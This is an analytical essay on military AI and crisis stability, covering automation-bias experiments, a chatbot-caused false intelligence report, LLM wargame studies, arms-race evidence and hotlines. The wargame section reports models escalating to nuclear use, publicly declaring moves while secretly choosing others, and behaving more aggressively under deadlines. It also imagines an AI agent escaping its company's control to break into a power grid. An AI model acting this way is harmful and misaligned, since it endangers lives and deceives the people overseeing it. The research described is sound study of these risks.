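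Rejecting a system's correct output can be as deadly as trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

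Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed an experiment that can detect both errors and ran it with 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each of ten pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received an opinion, which could be wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Over-reliance on the AI was highest among people who knew a little about the technology and lower among those who knew more.

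In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also been to university. They looked at cases in which the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but those are shares of all trials with AI advice, including trials in which the advice was right.)

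This comparison is less impressive because the public were worse at the task to begin with. In practice rounds without an adviser, cadets got 77 per cent of answers right and the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the adjustment may not fully remove so large a gap.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust much more common than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet saw five clear pictures, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI adviser, so about 524 trials should have paired a clear picture with an AI adviser. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer.

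Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a human or a program made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible as long as the description is true, but if a contractor or commander oversells a system, well-trained officers may be the ones who trust it.

The cadets were also students answering a short survey, with no fear or fatigue and nobody's life at risk. The AI in the test only labelled aircraft, whereas language models give fluent explanations with their answers. Defense One (2026) cites January research from Wharton that found people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the answer is wrong.

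### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation after officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

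Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and secret intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. This second step may have done as much harm as the first, because officers are used to relying on such reports, whereas they would have seen a chatbot's answer as something to check.

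According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four anonymous sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor Central Command responded, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Later retellings, such as NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* in October, still rely on CNN.

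Four sources are reasonable evidence that a false report set an operation in motion, but there is no published document or named witness, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Bad intelligence about Chinese cargo predates chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious but did not retaliate by force. In that case, though, the two governments had weeks to argue about the accusation before anyone searched the ship.

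The analyst in 2026 apparently made an honest mistake, but someone else could cause a similar error deliberately. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports a warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, that simple AI tools let hostile actors undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. An article in War on the Rocks lists "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party draws two rivals into a fight, among the dangers of faster and less reliable information. For example, a group that wanted the United States to board a Chinese ship might need only a convincing false manifest.

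### When nobody is on board

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days, and the dispute occupied the leaders of both countries. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. It returned the drone within a week, and few people remember the incident.

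In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested whether people show more restraint when the aircraft they lose is a drone. He had national security professionals play crisis games that differed only in whether their group had deployed a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups with drones showed more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. Lin-Greenberg's explanation is partly emotional, since there are no deaths to avenge, and partly practical, since a government can more easily let the loss pass.

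This finding fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the same incident shows why drones may also cause more clashes, since the lack of a crew may have made Iran more willing to shoot. An Iranian commander said that his forces could have hit a crewed American plane nearby, with about 35 people on board, and chose not to.

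The net effect of crewless patrols depends on how many more clashes they cause and how much less dangerous each one is. Suppose that crewed patrols lead to one clash a year, with a 5 per cent chance that it turns into serious fighting. If crewless patrols lead to five clashes, each with a 1 per cent chance, the yearly risk is almost the same, at 4.9 per cent. With ten clashes it nearly doubles, to 9.6 per cent. Lin-Greenberg's wargames provide evidence on how dangerous each clash is, but not on how many more there would be.

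### Language models in simulated crises

Research on how language models behave in a crisis began with simple games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and partly repeats their experiment. In each game, eight copies of one model each played a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for using nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most.

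The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts. They gave 214 national security experts, playing in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices largely resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models' choices strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A model that cannot reflect such a difference is a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader would react.

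Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical skill could reduce the escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either its instructions or its "temperature", a setting for how random its word choices are. The "planning" instruction was to think about how to pursue its goals without provoking unwanted reactions, and the "de-escalation" instruction was to think about ways to reduce risk.

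| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Planning instruction | 4.61 | 28% |
| De-escalation instruction | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model used nuclear weapons about six times in ten games, but never did so when given the de-escalation instruction. Countries still ended the games more hostile than they began. The scores also do not measure whether countries achieved anything, so a country that gave in to every demand could score very well.

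Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their results also suggest that a model's advice depends heavily on whoever writes its instructions, since fewer than fifty extra words can more than halve the escalation. A staff officer who asked for bold options could presumably increase it, and a minister who read only the answer would not know what the officer had asked for.

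In the most elaborate simulations so far, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, a model publicly declared what it would do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the declaration. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numerical scale Payne used to rank them.

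At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent, the figure press accounts have stressed. Signalling covered alerts, posturing and demonstrations, without any use of a weapon against the enemy. More alarmingly, at least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The exception appears to be a long, slow game between two copies of GPT-5.2.

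| Share of each model's games | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had built in random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. The other side saw the result but was not told it was an accident. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

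GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond threatening a strategic attack. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a model that appears cautious in a test without a deadline may not remain so when told that time is running out, as it well might be in a crisis.

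The rules of Payne's games could account for much of the violence. The models played leaders with assigned temperaments, one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and some were told that an opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner. A reply in War on the Rocks describes a few runs with no specified goals, in which the models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The reply suggests that a game's objectives cause the escalation, not a disposition in the models, but acknowledges that the runs do not show which of the two changes mattered. No human players took part in Payne's games, so nobody knows whether people would have been more peaceful under the same rules.

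Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Their realistic use is to advise staff, so a smaller result may matter more than the simulated nuclear wars. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that eight models all recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. An American official and a Chinese official who put the same question to the same model could get different advice only because of their countries, and the American might not notice because they would not have seen the other answer.

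None of these experiments tested what leaders would do with the advice. The games measured what language models write under certain instructions, and the aircraft test measured how people treat a simple label. A better experiment would put experienced officials through the same crisis with and without advice of known quality from a language model.

### How AI could calm a crisis

Better sensors could make false alarms rarer. If a satellite system and a radar network each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. Software can compare the two in seconds, a task Petrov had to do by himself. But the errors are no longer independent if the same program interprets both sets of data.

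AI can also give people more time to think, as in the encounter at sea, and may make them more careful. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a workshop on an imaginary Taiwan crisis in which experts could use a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. Carnegie concludes that AI might slow decisions down by raising questions people have to answer. The delay would be welcome in a dispute that lasts for days but dangerous with a missile two minutes away. People also don't always react as Carnegie's experts did, as the case of the analyst with the Chinese ship's manifest shows.

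Designers can build in pauses. The Belfer Center points to automated warnings that stop an engagement when they detect certain risks, although it also fears that relying too much on AI would leave less room for diplomacy. For the two patrol boats, a rule that neither may fire until a person has confirmed the attack would have stopped the loop. Under such a rule, a navy may lose a boat to a real attack, but it can accept that loss more easily if the boat has no crew.

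A government may also react mainly to what an attack does, whether or not AI was involved. Crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 give this some support. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

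AI can determine whether a missile is fired at all, even if a government that has lost a ship probably cares more about its dead sailors than about the software that aimed the missile. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, Beijing would have reacted to the boarding and might never have learned that a chatbot had caused it.

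## What rivals believe about each other's AI

In a crisis, leaders act on their analysts' peacetime estimates of the other side's AI, and these can differ widely. In October 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief told the *Financial Times* that the United States had already lost the AI contest with China. At about the same time, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, according to Bresnick's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). These assessments conflict, probably because each came from people who knew their own side's failures in detail and saw the other side mainly through its announcements.

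### Why AI strength is hard to see

In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 satellite photographs helped American analysts conclude that it had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, not the hundreds that some had forecast. Photographs of a data centre, however, cannot show whether the software inside can find a launcher under a camouflage net.

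Performance also depends on data and training. Two armies could start with the same published model and get very different results if one had trained it on thousands of hours of combat video. Conditions matter too. Maven's accuracy was poor in bad weather, and a rival that saw such a system demonstrated only under clear skies would overestimate it. Even the owner may be unsure how well a system will perform, since several of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

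Outsiders can observe some of what goes into military AI, such as chips, electricity use and purchasing notices, and they can look at civilian products. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests treating Chinese civilian decision-making software as a rough measure of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, will be able to do. This could overestimate the PLA, which may be unable to connect a good civilian model to its old radios, or underestimate it, since it may have a secret system better than anything on sale.

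As with cyber weapons, revealing a military AI capability helps an enemy counter it, but hiding it deters nobody, so a state may claim that its AI is strong without offering proof. A state can easily say this whether or not it is true, so its rival learns little from the claim. Companies that sell military software and officials who want bigger budgets also have reasons to exaggerate, including about the threat from abroad.

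### Cheap threats

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (December 2025), a Belfer Center report by a Harvard study group, argues that autonomous weapons make a state's threats to use force in a dispute more credible, because they let it project power precisely and cheaply without mobilising a large force.

A threat can also be less informative when it is cheap to make. Suppose a rival that makes a demand is equally likely to be serious or bluffing, and that a serious rival always sends forces to back the demand. If this means mobilising an army, perhaps only one bluffer in five would do it, so a government that sees the army mobilise should raise its estimate that the rival is serious from 50 to 83 per cent. If it only means sending drones, four bluffers in five might do it, and the estimate should rise to just 56 per cent.

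The Belfer argument is stronger for small threats. A government may find it easy to carry out a drone strike that puts no crew at risk, so its opponent has good reason to expect one. But the opponent cannot tell how far that government would go in a larger fight.

### Planning for the worst

Uncertainty about a rival's AI can lead to an arms build-up even when both sides think the threat is probably not real. Suppose planners see a 30 per cent chance that a rival's software can find their mobile missiles. Protecting the missiles would cost $10 billion and prevent a $100 billion loss if the software works. Because protection is worth buying whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, the planners buy it.

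The rival sees new launchers and decoys, but not the reasoning behind them. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the planners' country intends to attack. If a country planning an attack would build up nine times out of ten, and a merely cautious one six times out of ten, seeing the build-up should raise the rival's estimate to 39 per cent. The rival then takes precautions of its own, which the planners may misread in turn.

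Qi (2021), in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability*, notes that a nuclear power can upset the strategic balance with AI abilities that others only think it has. A government could correct that false impression by revealing that its software is weak, but few would want to do so.

### Fighting before it is too late

Worst-case planning normally leads to more spending, but it could also lead to preventive war, which is war begun now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight soon because they expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength, but Germany would have had no reason to believe that promise.

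A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a costly war, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this can cause war even if neither side has any secrets. In his model, two states divide a steady flow of benefits, such as the income from a disputed territory. Either can start a war that settles the division for good but destroys some of the value. War breaks out if the rising state's power grows by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. If each side has its own cost of war, the declining state fights when

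δp₂ − p₁ > c_D + δc_R

The symbols mean:

- p₁: the rising state's chance of winning if war comes now.
- p₂: its chance of winning if war comes in the next period, after its power has grown.
- δ: the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
- c_D and c_R: what war costs the declining state and the rising state in each period, as a share of the benefits in dispute.

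Suppose a period is a year, the territory yields 1 unit of income a year, δ is 0.95, p₁ is 0.5, and each side's cost is 0.05. The discounted value of all the income is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 a year, which is worth 9 in total.

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole income this year and, in each later year, whatever the rising state could not gain by fighting. If p₂ is 0.6, the rising state could get 0.55 a year by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.45. Waiting is then worth 1 + 19 × 0.45, or about 9.6, so the declining state does not fight. If p₂ is 0.75, it can keep only 0.3 a year, waiting is worth 6.7, and it fights. It switches from waiting to fighting when p₂ reaches about 0.63.

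The declining state may only suspect that its rival is about to pull ahead. If it expects p₂ either to stay at 0.5 or to rise to 0.75, it fights once it puts the chance of a rise above about 52 per cent. It could therefore start a war over a breakthrough that never happens. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Peace holds at a p₂ of 0.6 only because these figures assume that the declining state gets the best terms its rival would accept. If the rising state could dictate terms each year, it would offer just enough to prevent a war that year, and a p₂ of 0.53 would be enough for the declining state to fight.

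The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.75 in equal steps over five years, waiting is worth about 9.2 to the declining state. Fighting would get it 9, slightly less, so peace holds.

Powell shows that a large first-strike advantage can prevent a peaceful settlement, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose two patient states are equally strong except for the advantage of attacking first, and war would destroy 10 per cent of what is at stake. If the first attacker has more than about a 56 per cent chance of winning, no way of dividing it will keep both states from attacking. Faster targeting can raise that chance.

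### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is nuclear retaliation. In the model, the losses from war are a modest share of the benefits in dispute, and the result depends heavily on that share. The other assumptions in this table are unchanged.

| Cost of war to each side | Chance of winning next year at which the declining state fights now | Belief in a rise to 0.75 needed for war |
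|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.57 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 52% |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 93% |
| 0.15 | 0.83 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 0.25 | None | Not even certainty is enough |

If war would do each side damage above about 0.23, the declining state keeps the peace even if its rival would be certain to win a war next year. A nuclear exchange would do far more damage than that. A state that attacked because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent in a few years would be attacking a rival that can retaliate today.

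The model also leaves out the options states have between peace and all-out war. A government that would never risk a nuclear exchange might still consider a blockade, a cyber attack on a weapons laboratory, or sabotage of the data centres where a rival trains its most advanced AI.

The model also assumes that the declining state cannot affect its rival's rise in power. Powell acknowledges in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that his condition seems to need a very large shift in power, and that states can offset part of a shift by spending more on arms. A country behind in AI can copy open-weight models or buy decoys. War might not stop that rise either, since the winner would have to keep the loser from rebuilding its software.

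The theory of preventive war is hard to test against history because it concerns how leaders expected power to shift. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) points out that data on states' actual strength do not measure those expectations. With AI, even the present balance is hard to measure, so rivals' expectations may depend largely on what each government says and buys.

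### The American strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a strategy on 9 January headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", in which its head, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to become "AI-first". AFCEA, a defence electronics association, names the seven projects meant to set the pace, including Swarm Forge, Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists the advantages Hegseth wants to build on: computing power, innovative models, enterprising companies, capital markets and data from past operations.

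Hegseth's main concern is speed. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a "model parity" requirement, meant to give the forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth, "Speed wins; speed dominates", and reports that his AI office will measure how quickly each project deploys its tools. A Chinese planner could take this as proof that the United States is about to pull ahead, or as a sign that it has been slow so far.

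The US defence budget is just as open to interpretation. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for financial year 2027, 42 per cent more than in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the request included $75 billion for drones and defences against them. Of this, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) reports that the group's share would by itself be one of the world's ten largest defence budgets, larger than Ukraine's or Israel's.

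The increase of more than 200-fold looks like a wartime mobilisation only because the group had been a small testing office. Compared with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon had requested a year earlier for autonomous systems of all kinds, the increase is roughly fourfold. Much of the new money would pay for drones, operator training and supplies, not AI. The money had also only been requested, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of it depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, rather than the usual yearly vote.

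### China's ambitions and doubts

Chinese officials divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) vehicles and modern weapons, "informatization" adds networks and precision strikes, and "intelligentization" adds AI. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 required the PLA to speed up the combined development of all three, and the Communist Party kept this goal in its proposals for the next plan. Liu Guozhi, a Chinese general quoted by Bresnick, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

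The PLA has published no official account of how it would fight an intelligentized war, but some of its work is visible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center. Cole McFaul of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was surprised by how wide a range of AI technology the PLA sought from universities and private companies.

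Chinese experts are less confident than these ambitions suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. Some complaints were basic, such as one from officers at the Dalian Naval Academy that some military data existed only on paper. Other writers said that China had not fought a war for more than four decades, so it had little combat data to train software on, and that its exercises were too mild to fill the gap. They also criticised Chinese sensors, communications and testing.

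Qi wrote in 2021 that China had an advantage in data because it faced fewer obstacles to collecting and using it. China could have that advantage and still lack military data, because shopping records and street cameras reveal little about what an American destroyer looks like on radar in a storm.

Most of the 59 articles also warned that new technology could harm strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races, and by making escalation harder to control. Some authors worried that people would rely too heavily on AI, or that cyber and autonomous weapons might attack nuclear command systems. Most authors still favoured developing such weapons because they thought doing so gave China its best chance of winning a future war.

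These majorities are weaker evidence than they seem because of how Bresnick chose his articles. He searched for terms such as "strategic stability" and "deterrence" together with "artificial intelligence", so he was likely to find authors who worry about stability. He then concentrated on articles about obstacles, which naturally find fault with Chinese technology. The authors may not know about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. The study is good evidence that these fears exist among Chinese experts, but not of how common they are or whether generals share them. It also ends in 2022, before the recent rapid progress of Chinese language models.

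### Russia

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, and in 2025 Russia created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. Its most visible progress has been in Ukraine, with drones such as the Tyuvik and the AI-guided Shahed. The Shahed used an Nvidia computer, so Russia still relied on an American design for an important part.

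Russia's nuclear programmes suggest that it worries about American missile defences. In 2018 Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as one of several weapons that could get past them. Poseidon would have to steer itself across an ocean, which requires reliable navigation far more than the latest language model.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet the usual scholarly definition of an arms race, in which rivals increase their arms or military spending unusually fast because of each other.

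Spending figures from the time mostly support him. Qi puts the Pentagon's unclassified AI budget at $600 million in 2016 and $2.5 billion in 2021. That is growth of 33 per cent a year, but the 2021 budget was only about a third of one per cent of American military spending. The Belfer Center cites estimates of worldwide military AI spending of $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, with a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. The 2023 figure was less than half of one per cent of world military spending.

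The American request for 2027 comes closer to meeting the definition, because drones and autonomy would receive nearly 4 per cent of a much larger budget. China's published defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year recently, a typical rate for the country, and includes no separate figure for AI.

The motives are also mixed. Replicator was explicitly a response to China's larger forces. But Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, defended the new request by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). After the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the United States would have had good reason to buy more drones even if China had no AI.

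In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) argues that China and the United States each see the other's deployments as pressure to catch up, although China says it does not seek an AI arms race. Qi fears they could "win the race but lose security". He also thinks their situation is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both want to use AI to shift the balance in their favour, not just to protect what they have.

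The competition in drones could reasonably be called an arms race if Congress provides the money and China responds. The evidence is weaker for military AI as a whole, mainly because nobody outside China can say how much China spends on it or why. Scharre warned that the competition could be dangerous even without an arms race, because militaries might cut back on testing to deploy AI before their rivals. The American rules on model parity and deployment speed add to the pressure to do this, whatever the final budget.

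### From a good model to a capable force

A country can lead the world in AI models without having the most capable armed forces, because soldiers may take years to get the models and learn to use them. The Royal Navy completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at fighting with carriers. They had trained more pilots, built better naval aircraft and worked out how to use them in large numbers.

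Suppose one country has the best models but takes two years to get each into service, while its rival is seven months behind but needs only one year. The leader's forces use software 24 months behind the best available, while the rival's software is 19 months behind, so the rival has newer software in the field despite its weaker laboratories. If the leader could cut its two years to 30 days, as Hegseth wants, its forces would have software about 18 months newer than the rival's.

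The Pentagon's record with AI is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) cites Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that it has historically made too little use of AI. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and failed repeatedly in tests. Maven is the main success, but its officers had years to build the data links and habits it relies on.

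China has different obstacles. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, names its dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and a centralised command that may struggle to use decision-support software. NBR suggests that centralisation could also encourage adoption, because leaders who distrust corrupt or disloyal generals may want software to do some of those generals' work. The PLA might then adopt AI quickly, but with little regard for how well it worked in battle.

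Slow adoption makes preventive war less likely because it spreads a shift in power over several years. In the example based on Powell's condition, a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 led to war if it happened over one year but not over five. A laboratory breakthrough is therefore less dangerous than it looks if the armed forces need years to adopt it. But rivals can read about a new model on the day of its release, while the paper records and failed tests that delay its military use may stay secret for years.

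## Hotlines, pledges of human control and arms limits

Rivals that cannot judge each other's AI can still make a war between them less likely through confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their arms. Arms control goes further and restricts what states may own or do. Both work best when each side can check for itself whether the other complies, which is hard when the weapon is largely software.

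### What a state has to reveal

| Problem | Measures | What a state must reveal | How a rival could detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Hotlines, notifications, rules for encounters | Who answers the line, when and where it will exercise, how its ships will behave | By watching ships and aircraft; a false message is harder to detect |
| Loss of control | Pledges that humans decide, testing standards | How orders reach a weapon, and how the weapon performed in tests | Hardly at all without access to software and records |
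| Capability | Limits or bans | How many weapons it has, where they are and what their software can do | By counting and inspecting hardware; software can change after the inspection |

A state reveals more by proving that a person approves every shot than by announcing a drone exercise. The announcement gives away a date and a place, which a rival's satellites would probably have found anyway. To prove human control, the state has to open its software and command procedures to inspection, and an inspector who understands them may also learn how to defeat them.

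### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. It carried text rather than speech, which gave both sides time to translate and consider each message.

The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 (War on the Rocks, 2026). In 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the Sixth Fleet sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline what the aircraft were doing. Soviet ships were shadowing the fleet, so Moscow could compare the message with what its own crews saw.

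The United States and the Soviet Union added to their hotline in 1987 by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

Hotlines do not prevent governments from lying or refusing to talk. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

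A message about AI is most convincing if it includes information a liar would not want to reveal. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which breaks into a Chinese power company. If Washington sent Beijing a list of the network addresses the agent uses and instructions for blocking it, Chinese engineers could check the story and stop the damage. Beijing would learn little from a bare denial. To share these details, Washington would have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal something about the model.

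Hotlines are less useful when events move fast. In the imaginary encounter between two destroyers, the captain had about a minute to decide, which is too little time for capitals to draft, translate and answer a message. A hotline could still help to prevent further shots after the first.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Ships and aircraft of the two navies regularly harassed each other in those years, and any collision could have led to shooting. The 1972 agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other, use agreed signals, and refrain from mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

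Neither navy had to reveal anything about its weapons. If a Soviet destroyer trained its guns on an American ship, the American crew could photograph it. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, writing in 1985, judged the agreement a quiet success, because serious incidents became rarer and the yearly meetings continued when relations were bad. (Relations had also been improving when the two sides signed, so the agreement may not deserve all the credit.)

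The agreement did little about submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The agreement also could not prevent deliberate force. In February 1988 two American warships entered Soviet-claimed waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. Moscow knew what they were doing and objected to it, and two Soviet warships bumped them.

China and the United States followed part of this model in January 1998 with a maritime consultation agreement. It was the first confidence-building mechanism between their militaries, according to United Daily News' *US and China hold maritime military safety talks* (2026). The agreement provided for regular meetings but set few rules, and it did not prevent the collision near Hainan three years later. The two militaries added rules of behaviour for encounters in 2014. They reviewed how well both sides had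 followed these rules at a meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese and American officers had also set up a crisis communication group, which met in October 2020, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*. In August 2022 China suspended military channels in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the then speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi. The two countries agreed to restore them only in November 2023. Beijing treats such channels partly as a reward for good relations, so they may close when relations are worst.

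The United States and China reached their first agreement on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". To verify this, each country would need to see the other's nuclear command procedures, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. But both have a reason to keep the promise without verification, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval.

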